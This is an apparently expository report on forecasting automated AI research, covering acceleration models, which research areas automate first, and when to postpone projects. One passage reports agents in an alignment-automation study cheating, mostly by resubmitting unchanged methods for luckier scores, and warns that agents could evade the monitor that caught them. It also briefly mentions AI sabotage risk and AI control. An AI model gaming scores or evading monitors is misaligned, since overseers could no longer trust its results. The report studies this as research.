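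While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *R* is the number of chips, *C*, times the work that each can do, so *R* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *k* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

With a fixed number of chips, only the last factor changes. Progress accelerates if *λ*/*β* is greater than 1, because each improvement then raises the growth rate. If the ratio is less than 1, each improvement lowers the growth rate.

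This ratio is measurable before anyone automates research. As long as both grow steadily, it equals the number of times that software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, mostly by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *λ*/*β* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
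| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The method can be crude. The last estimate divides the yearly efficiency gain of a typical algorithm (28%) by the yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates (about 7%) to get 4. Eth and Davidson trust the image recognition estimate more. They adjust upwards to a best guess of 1 to 4, because these figures leave out fine-tuning and entirely new abilities.

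However, the historical data come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress that the method attributes to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Bigger computers also kept giving researchers new ideas to try, which would stop on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

That range includes 1, so we can't tell from the model whether progress would accelerate. The model is more informative about the first year. Suppose software first doubles in 30 days. If the ratio is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the present growth of AI capacity from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If the ratio is 2, the next doublings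 take 21, 15, 11 and 7.5 days. The group would notice a big change in its field either way, and would have only a few months before it could tell which ratio was right.

Training time is another obstacle, because a new model can't start improving its successor until it has been trained. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time.

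Lermen uses a simpler model in which research ability grows in proportion to itself. This gives steady exponential growth and amounts to assuming that *λ*/*β* is exactly 1. He acknowledges that the model assumes automated researchers can overcome slow experiments, limited data and hardware, and diminishing returns, which are the points in dispute.

### A calculation for 2026

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough, while people still do much of the work, to make acceleration self-sustaining. AI progress would then keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

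The proposed feedback loop has three links: research makes algorithms more efficient, efficient algorithms make models more capable, and capable models make research more productive. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of the three links' strengths is greater than 1.

- For the first link, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that go into research. Equal growth rates give a strength of 1.
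- For the second, each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- For the third, hardly any direct evidence exists.

The third link must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

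To estimate how far off this is, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but they think fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though getting stronger.

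An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

The first link is uncertain too. Published estimates of algorithmic progress go up to tenfold a year. Using that figure with the others unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be high enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23%.

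Different reasonable inputs therefore give opposite answers. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists, had already called the calculation very loose in a July note for METR (2026). They found no overwhelming evidence of a shortage of data, training computers or experiments, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Acceleration might also stay limited to a narrow set of abilities. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so AI could improve quickly at coding and mathematics but slowly at work that is harder to check. The field around Project 1 could then change every few months, while the arguments in Project 2 continued much as before. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, but they note that a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would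 help in every domain.

### Ord's reasons for doubt

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but improbable. He told Wiblin that much depends on whether AI progress is mostly hill climbing, in which researchers make small changes to the current design and keep whatever helps. Today's models may be able to do that, and if small changes are enough, he thinks growth could be explosive. Progress may instead depend on rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence out of networks of simple connected units. Models have not yet shown that they can produce such ideas.

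People who expect acceleration can reply that more labour also means more attempts at rare ideas. One of the five researchers in the 2024 interviews expected a change as large as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within three to ten years, and thought abundant AI labour would bring it much sooner. This argument holds if many mediocre attempts can together produce a good idea. Kirgis and colleagues found that the ideas of the agents they tested became narrower the longer the agents worked, which gives some reason to doubt that.

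In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord also objects that equations like Eth and Davidson's treat improvement as continuous, whereas real improvements arrive in rounds. A round may take seconds if AI is rewriting the software around a model, months if it is finding a better way to train one, and decades if it is inventing a new way to manufacture chips. The quick rounds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out.

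Suppose each round of improvement doubles AI's research ability, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 30% less time than the one before. If rounds could become arbitrarily short, infinitely many would fit into 40 months. If no round can take less than three months, only seven fit into that period, and ability grows 128-fold. Ord proves more generally that growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks that is very unlikely. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up until rounds were as short as possible, continue at that faster rate for some time, and then level off.

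Eth and Davidson do not expect literal infinity either, and the distinction matters less for planning than for theory. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would pack a decade of progress into each year. The length of a round, meaning the gap between one newly trained model and its successor, is mostly useful to the group as something to watch, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report it. If it stays at several months, the most extreme scenarios are not happening yet.

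### Why the overall record looks steady

Epoch AI's index has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year. How strongly this counts against a feedback loop depends on how large an acceleration would have to be before it showed in the index. Readers can check this with the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold. The index rises 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in the two combined, so it should gain about 17 points a year, which is close to its actual gain. If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would have grown ninefold a year and the index would have gained about 24 points. That 7-point difference would be obvious over a full year, but over three months it comes to less than two points, and the index can change by a whole point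 from one Claude model to the next.

The steady slope is therefore good evidence that AI had not greatly sped up progress by the end of 2025. It is weak evidence about the second half of 2026, and even weaker evidence about unreleased models.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an infectious disease. If the number is above 1, an improvement in one generation of AI leads to a larger one in the next, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Neither steady nor rapid progress shows which is the case, because the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be very fast while it is below 1, for instance because companies are buying a lot of chips.

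Naam found that OpenAI's systems improved more slowly than forecast on real research tasks, which is relevant to the third link in the economists' loop. If models improve faster on benchmarks than at real research, each point on a benchmark index adds less to productivity, and the 15% threshold is harder to reach.

Those who expect acceleration can answer that agents don't need to manage long tasks alone to be valuable. OpenAI moved a rapidly growing share of its research computing power to coding agents, though it could have used those chips for experiments. OpenAI could be wrong about how much the agents help, but it gave up more to use them than it would have by making an optimistic statement.

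METR's November report on Anthropic is the most important evidence since October, and it favours acceleration. At the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred from it, a two-year grant would cover 3.4 years' worth of progress. But one estimate for one company can't show whether the pace is only faster or will keep rising on its own. A second estimate, made the same way a few months later, would be more useful to a planner than another forecast.

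### Delays from outside the laboratory

Even a strong feedback loop needs chips, electricity, money and permission. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancelled projects over three years were worth $85 billion. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone but reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model with new policies. They take this as a reason to give political barriers more weight.

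These delays affect one another through funding. Better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for the chips that train the next models. Anything that delays sales of a model therefore also slows chip purchases. In the longer run, spending on AI can't keep growing faster than the economy that pays for it.

The effect on dates depends on the kind of delay. Lermen gives figures for a rough calculation of what a shortage of chips or power would do. The computing power available to AI companies has doubled about every seven months, and better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight. Together they double the effective supply every 1 / (1/7 + 1/8) months, or about 3.7. Take an event that these trends put in June 2028, 20 months after the group's grant begins:

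| Growth of computing power | Effective supply doubles every | Event moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months, as now | 3.7 months | June 2028 |
| Doubles every 14 months | 5.1 months | January 2029 |
| Stops | 8 months | May 2030 |

Halving the growth of computing power would move the event from within the grant period to just after it. The actual delays would be longer if better algorithms depend on bigger computers, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

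A pause in training, by contrast, normally delays the company's next model by no more than the length of the pause, and by less if the company keeps receiving chips and its staff keep working on the model. It doesn't slow competitors. Ord, who favours a moratorium that would last until society decided to lift it, admits that chips could pile up in the meantime and leave many developers ready to race. He also thinks a long moratorium could come to seem normal and get easier to maintain. A planner who takes that possibility seriously should put some probability on automated research not arriving for a very long time, rather than just move every date back by a few months.

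Companies can also finish a model and decide not to release it. The group would then wait longer for its better assistant, and Projects 1 and 2 would continue roughly as planned. Project 3 would get no extra time, because the company could already be relying on the kind of research the project is supposed to test.

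## Which kinds of research are likely to be automated first

AI will probably not take over the group's three projects at the same time. In the summer of 2026, two teams reported on research by agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. One team's agents found better methods for well-defined safety problems than experienced researchers had proposed. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents two open questions, and experts rejected the papers the agents wrote. The teams used different software and judged success differently, but much of the difference in results probably comes from the kind of work.

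### What makes research easy to automate

Quick, easy checking matters most, because it allows both training and search by trial and error. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that developers can train a model directly on the results of a check. If this takes 10,000 graded attempts, a program that grades one a minute would finish in a week, while an expert who needs a working day for each would take about 40 years. Even without training, people who can tell good results from bad can keep adjusting an agent's instructions and software until it does the job.

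Search means producing many candidates and throwing away the ones that fail. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had agents write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Their best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Because the computer rejects failed proofs, nobody has to read hundreds of them to find the nine good ones. A basic agent that only alternated between writing and checking solved the same problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones, so the check seems to have mattered more than the agent's design.

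The check also has to be reliable. If 20 out of 1,000 ideas work and the check wrongly passes 1% of the rest, researchers get 20 good ideas and about 10 bad ones. If it wrongly passes 10%, they get 98 bad ones and may be worse off than before.

Several other properties help:

- A clear specification tells an agent what would count as finished. Without one, it can answer an easier question than its users had in mind.
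- Fast feedback allows more attempts. Half-hour experiments fit 96 times into two days, while a three-month training run fits four times into a year.
- Plentiful data gives a model examples to learn from. Some work leaves few. In Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), one researcher describes dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which papers rarely mention.
- Short tasks leave less room for errors to pile up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without error 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. It does better if it can notice its mistakes, which again depends on checking.

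Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, adds another property, the number of fields the work combines. He notes that these properties tend to occur together, which may be why people who start from different properties often arrive at similar rankings.

### Three classifications

Owen, of Epoch AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers in 2024 and sorted their tasks by how easy they seemed to automate. Debugging, monitoring training runs and writing code for the first version of an experiment looked easier. It was unclear how easily planning experiments in detail or making existing systems more efficient could be automated. Choosing a research direction and interpreting results looked harder.

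All eight experts expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from a plain-language description. One thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper bound. Kirgis's agents could already run hundreds of experiments in 2026, so the two who expected this ability were right and, if anything, expected it too late. The prediction that implementation would be automated first has held up well so far.

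Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, but new data or mathematical proof can settle many disputes. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in much of philosophy. His categories don't depend on how much insight the work takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

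Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith worries most about the conceptual kind, because people have a poor record of agreeing on conceptual questions. He says it could be easier to automate than he fears, because models are already decent at philosophy and the work doesn't require waiting for experiments.

Africa divides alignment research into four categories and gave a forecast for each in March 2026:

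| Category | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical work | Run a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation of most tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work in one field | Design a new test for a particular ability | If METR's recent trend holds, agents manage tasks of about a week by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
| C. Formalisation | Define deception precisely enough to test for it | A gain of roughly two times from AI help, with no larger change within 18 months |
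| D. Strategic judgement | Decide what the field should work on | Probably last, with no substantial automation within 18 months |

The forecast for category A looks about right, judging by the engineering in Kirgis's study. The 18 months for C and D run until September 2027, so those forecasts are still unresolved. They are also based on less evidence. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin and asks readers to tell him of any good benchmark. For strategic judgement, he relies mostly on the fact that even people who expect rapid automation had not claimed it.

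The classifications all place debugging among the first tasks to be automated and setting research agendas among the last. They differ on work in between, such as Project 1. Carlsmith would call more efficient training easy to automate because a number measures the improvement. Owen's interviewees were unsure, since improving an existing system can take deep knowledge of it. Inventing a new algorithm falls into Africa's category B. Owen's interviewees considered interpreting an experiment hard, while Carlsmith treats it as ordinary science. When work is hard to do but easy to check, or the reverse, a planner has to decide which difficulty better predicts how early it will be automated.

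### A score for ten research areas

Jan Wehner turned such properties into numbers. He asked in which order ten areas of AI research would become ten times as fast because of AI, and scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that should speed up sooner. The scores for two of the areas show how the model works:

| Factor | Weight | Alignment theory | Improving pre-training |
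|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 2.12 | 3.12 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 6.12 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.00 | 7.75 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 1.38 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 10.00 | 2.12 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 1.88 | 9.38 |

Wehner skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on each area and made his own ratings. He had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area for insight. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to rate everything, and gave his own judgement five-eighths of the weight in the average. The two decimal places come from this averaging and don't mean the scores are precise.

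An area's total is its weighted average. For alignment theory, this is

(1.0 × 2.12 + 1.5 × 1.50 + 0.2 × 3.00 + 2.5 × 1.38 + 2.5 × 10.00 + 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.88) / 8.6 = 34.76 / 8.6 = 4.04

Of the 34.76 points, 25 come from the single factor of labour against computing power. Theorists need hardly any chips, so the area gets full marks there and very low marks almost everywhere else. Leaving that factor out changes the ranking considerably:

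| Area | Wehner's score | Without the labour factor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software (tools and task planning around a model) | 7.35 | 7.65 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 | 7.84 |
| Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 | 7.18 |
| Post-training (later training that shapes behaviour) | 6.21 | 6.96 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 5.93 | 5.23 |
| AI control (containing models that may misbehave) | 5.78 | 4.82 |
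| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 5.53 | 4.57 |
| Improving pre-training (the main training run) | 5.37 | 6.70 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people check AI) | 4.76 | 3.94 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.60 |
| Average of the five safety areas | 5.21 | 4.03 |
| Average of the five capabilities areas | 6.45 | 7.27 |

Wehner expects capabilities research to speed up earlier than safety research, except for pre-training, which would speed up later than most safety research. Without the labour factor, this exception disappears and every capabilities area scores higher than every safety area.

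The labour factor measures how much extra researchers would help, whereas most of the others measure whether AI could do the researchers' work. Adding the factors lets a high score on one offset a low score on another, but an area where AI is useless would not speed up even if a million competent theorists would help it. Multiplying the factors, with the same weights, would reduce this problem and lower alignment theory's score from 4.04 to 2.67. It would be clearer still to ask first whether AI can do the work and, only if it can, how much extra labour would help.

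Anyone using such a score should therefore leave out each factor in turn and see whether the decision changes. They should also score the work itself instead of its field. Project 2 is about explaining models, so it would count as interpretability and get 5.53, but the work involves arguing over definitions, which has much more in common with alignment theory.

### Agents that fix safety problems

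A safety problem can become easier to automate once somebody defines a score for measuring progress on it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested this on ten problems. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful.

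Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results and reuse one another's code.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

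The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement did not carry over when the agents worked towards only one benchmark. Much of the success therefore depended on people having chosen a varied set of tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are noisy, the highest one is partly luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen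 and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading companies might have had stronger ideas.

They also started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, but both sets of agents had read the same survey of human research and could drop an idea that failed.

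A monitor found 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent tried to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic had already given the early version some safety training, and the audit covered only the same ten problems.

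These agents ran short experiments and had a score to improve. Their software also kept them working by starting a fresh session after each attempt, whereas Kirgis's detector agent stopped trying new approaches after fourteen hours. Better software might therefore close part of the gap on open questions, but it would not supply the benchmarks, which people had selected and checked before the agents started.

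Much alignment research has no such benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even without sabotage by an AI system. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe, which is worse than knowing that they had failed.

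### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics is a useful test because many people thought it depended on human insight. When the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to one of them, showing that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down within a finite time.

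The Week reports that 10,000 agents produced the solution in 88 hours. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, say the proof copied their unpublished work, which would mean that some of the insight came from people. OpenAI denies the copying.

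In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 groups of results. It then announced results on three more long-standing problems, including a disproof of a long-accepted hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In early December, headlines collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reported that Alpöge, now at Anthropic, and Claude had posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Institute had not decided what to do about the prize, and the claim is too new to carry much weight in anyone's plans.

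In March, Africa expected well-specified mathematics to lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental machine learning. At the time, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Six months later, OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof, while agents were still failing at open-ended machine-learning research. Carlsmith's approach predicted this better. He counts mathematics as normal science because people are good at checking proofs, even when finding them takes a lot of insight. The need for insight is therefore a weak reason to expect that people will keep doing a project themselves.

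Checking results has required more than running Lean. OpenAI published about half of the October results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. It withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the written paper, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal. But Lean only guarantees the statement in the code, and a person still has to confirm that it is the statement people care about.

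Most of these problems were also famous, and human mathematicians had already stated them precisely. AI's success with them is weak evidence of whether it can find a good new question. In alignment theory, too, AI may be able to prove theorems about a safety method long before it can judge whether those theorems describe the danger people are worried about.

How easily people can check research also changes over time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that mathematics is changing because AI can translate ordinary proofs into checkable code. A field that looks hard to automate today could become much easier to automate if someone found a similar way to check its results.

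### Whether research taste is different

Most researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to have more trouble coming up with research ideas than carrying them out. Two possible explanations lead to different forecasts. Research taste might resist automation because it combines knowledge from many areas in ways nobody can write down. Or AI might be bad at it only because nobody has collected the data and built the tests.

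The data on how researchers choose projects are poor. Papers describe the projects that researchers chose and leave out the ones they rejected. A researcher may choose only a few dozen projects in a career, and it can take years to learn whether a choice was good. Africa expects strategic judgement to be automated last, but he also takes the other explanation seriously. He suggests that what people experience as intuition might be quite searchable, and that models could improve at it suddenly, as they did with language.

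Developers can train and test models to predict which experiments will work, because the results eventually show whether each prediction was right. Wen and colleagues' early results with this were promising. Chen and colleagues propose training such forecasters to choose which expensive experiments to run.

Research taste matters less when experiments are quick. If one idea in 50 works, agents need about 114 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. If better taste raises the rate to one in ten, they need only 22. With five agents working in parallel, that saves about nine hours if each experiment takes half an hour, and about 18 weeks if each takes a week. The finding that human ideas did not help Chen's agents is therefore weak evidence about research with slow experiments.

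It is also hard to train a model to judge which questions matter. No experiment will show whether alignment researchers should have worked on persuasion instead of weapons, and experts disagree even in hindsight. Training a model on expert opinion would teach it to agree with whichever experts the developers picked. Carlsmith notes that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right, so developers could train on those judgments of quality, but they would have less to train on than in science.

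Criticism is another part of taste that is hard to test. If a model flags a missing control experiment, a researcher can usually see whether the criticism is right, but if it finds nothing missing, the researcher can't confirm this without repeating the whole review.

At least where experiments are short, AI probably needs only more data and tests to get good at predicting what will work, and this could happen before the group's grant ends. People may remain responsible for judging what matters for longer, but nobody has good evidence on how much longer.

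### A checklist

The group can ask six questions about each project. The last is about speed, and matters only once AI can do the work.

| Question | Project 1: more efficient training | Project 2: a standard for explanations | Project 3: tests of AI-produced research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program tell a good result from a bad one? | Yes | No | Yes, for errors the group planted |
| Would two people agree on when it is finished? | Yes | Probably not | Mostly |
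| How many attempts fit into a month? | Hundreds of small ones, few large ones | A few, because people have to argue each one through | Many, if AI does the reviewing |
| Are there many examples to learn from? | Yes | Few, and people dispute them | Few so far |
| Can an agent finish a useful part in a day or two? | Yes | Yes, such as a list of difficult cases | Yes, such as a set of faulty experiments |
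| Would more labour help without more chips? | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |

AI will probably take over most of Project 1 before the other two. It will probably start with changes the group can test on small models. Ideas that work only at large scale will take longer to automate because each attempt costs so much.

How easily Project 2 can be automated depends on what the group decides a good explanation should do. If it should predict what a model does in new cases, agents can generate explanations, test their predictions and revise the explanations to score better, so that part of the project resembles Project 1. Deciding whether prediction is the right standard remains conceptual work.

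In Project 3, agents could soon plant errors in experiments, run the reviews and count how many errors the reviewers catch. People would still have to judge whether the planted errors resemble the ones that automated researchers make. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that nobody has thought of. The group can't plant those, so a high detection rate would not show that reviewers catch them.

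## When it pays to postpone a project

If AI will soon do most of Project 1, the group could save itself a lot of work by postponing it. Astronomers faced a similar choice in the 1990s with calculations that would take a computer years. The computing power that a fixed budget could buy doubled every 18 months, so a machine bought later might overtake one already running. The half-joking paper *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out how long to wait.

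### The waiting rule

Suppose a job would take *T* months with today's tools, and the tools double in speed every *d* months. Whoever starts the job must keep the same tools until the end. After a wait of *t* months the tools are 2^(*t*/*d*) times as fast, so the job finishes

*t* + *T* · 2^(−*t*/*d*)

months from now. Waiting slightly longer adds to the first term and shrinks the second. At the start, each month of waiting shortens the job by about *T* · ln 2 / *d* months. This is more than the month it costs only if *T* is greater than *d*/ln 2, which is 26 months when *d* is 18. Any shorter job finishes soonest if it starts at once.

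For longer jobs, setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

*t* = (*d*/ln 2) · ln(*T* · ln 2 / *d*)

After this wait, the job takes *d*/ln 2 months to run. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, a calculation that would take 41.2 months today should start in a year. It then runs for 26 months and finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately. They also point out that a 40-month calculation would finish at about the same time if it started two years later.

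Now suppose a research project would take 24 months with today's AI, and better AI doubles the team's speed every 12 months. Waiting helps because the project is longer than the 17.3-month threshold. The best wait is 5.7 months, and the project then finishes in month 23, one month sooner than if the team had started immediately.

Even that small gain depends on AI speeding up all of the work. If it speeds up only a share *s*, waiting helps only when *s* · *T* is greater than *d*/ln 2. A 24-month project that is half execution and half deciding and interpreting has only 12 months of work that AI will speed up. That is below the 17.3-month threshold, so the team should start now.

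The doubling time in the formula is also easy to get wrong. It refers to the speed of the team's own work, which rises much more slowly than METR's time horizons. Suppose a team works 1.3 times as fast with AI as without it, and a year later 1.7 times as fast. Its speed is then doubling every 31 months, and only projects longer than about 45 months would gain from waiting. If the team used the horizons' four-month doubling time instead, it would get a threshold of less than six months and postpone almost everything.

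### Upgrading along the way

Most research projects also break the rule that the tools stay the same. A team that starts today can switch to a better model when one comes out. Its speed at time *u* is then 2^(*u*/*d*), and the work it has done by month *x* adds up to

(*d*/ln 2) · (2^(*x*/*d*) − 1)

months' worth at today's speed. Setting this equal to 24, with *d* still at 12, gives a finish after about 15 months. The team that waited 5.7 months and then kept its tools needs 23.

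| Length of project with today's tools | Best wait if tools stay fixed | Finish after that wait | Finish if the team starts now and upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | Month 12 | Month 9 |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | Month 23 | Month 15 |
| 36 months | 12.7 months | Month 30 | Month 19 |
| 60 months | 21.5 months | Month 39 | Month 26 |

A team that can switch to better tools without losing time or work never finishes sooner by waiting, because it always has the same tools as a team that waited, plus the work it has already done. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, discussed the case for waiting in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (2024), starting from a thought experiment in which a faster ship that leaves later overtakes a starship. One of his readers replied that a project, unlike a starship that can't fit a new engine mid-flight, can adopt a new model partway through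 and keep its data, its tests and the team's understanding of the problem.

Some parts of a project are hard or impossible to upgrade once it has started. The clearest example is training a large AI model. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out when a developer should start a run that has to end by a fixed date, and found that the best length is the same *d*/ln 2. Using later estimates of how fast chips and algorithms improve, Epoch AI puts this at about nine months. A developer who can add chips during the run has no reason to wait for a bigger chip budget, because they can spend the money when it arrives. But the training method is mostly fixed at the start, so the prospect of better methods is still a reason to start later.

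The group can apply the same distinction within its own projects. In Project 1, it can rewrite its code at any time, but it can't repeat an expensive large run whenever a better idea turns up. Sevilla and colleagues note that developers who rent their chips have a strong incentive to wait and then train briefly on many chips close to the deadline. So the group should first design its method and test it on small models, then rent chips for the large runs near the end.

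Developers do not seem to follow the formula closely. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 paper from a student research programme, examined records of 95 training runs. The chips were on average two and a half years old at the time of the run, and developers got about half as much computing for their money as they would have with the best available chips. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, explained that progress was too hard to predict for this kind of optimisation. New chips came out only every year or two, so waiting a few months often gained nothing.

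AI models come out much more often, but they also improve in jumps. A simpler rule applies when a team expects a particular release and can't change tools after starting. Waiting *w* months for a model that makes the work *m* times as fast is worthwhile when *w* is less than *T* · (1 − 1/*m*), where *T* is the number of months the work would take with current tools. For example, a team with a six-month job can wait two months for a model that doubles its speed and still finish a month sooner. The team still has to be right about the release date, and in 2026 companies have shelved models they had planned to release.

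### Putting the projects in order

A group with several projects can postpone one and work on another while the tools for the first improve. Suppose Projects 1 and 2 would each take 12 months today, and within a year AI makes Project 1 four times as fast but Project 2 no faster. This simplifies what the evidence suggests about checkable and conceptual work. If the group does Project 1 first, each project takes 12 months, for a total of 24. If it does Project 2 first, Project 1 then takes only three months, for a total of 15.

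The forecast may be wrong, so the group should also see what happens in other cases:

| What AI does within a year | Project 1 first | Project 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Makes only Project 1 four times as fast | 24 months | 15 months |
| Speeds up neither project | 24 months | 24 months |
| Makes both four times as fast | 15 months | 15 months |
| Makes only Project 2 four times as fast | 15 months | 24 months |

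Reordering makes the group finish later only in the last case, where AI speeds up Project 2 but not Project 1. Doing Project 1 first would then take 15 months in total, because Project 2 would take only three, while the new order would take 24. That case is unlikely, since Project 1 has a score that agents can work towards and Project 2 has none. If AI speeds up neither project, both orders take 24 months, and the new order only delays Project 1's result by a year and brings Project 2's forward by a year.

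The example exaggerates the gain somewhat, because AI would also speed up Project 1 during the first year. If the speed of Project 1 doubled every six months and the group upgraded as it went, the group could finish Project 1 in 7.5 months by doing it first, and both projects in 19.5 months. Doing Project 2 first would still take about 15 months for both. The saving falls from nine months to about five, still far more than the one month saved by waiting idly.

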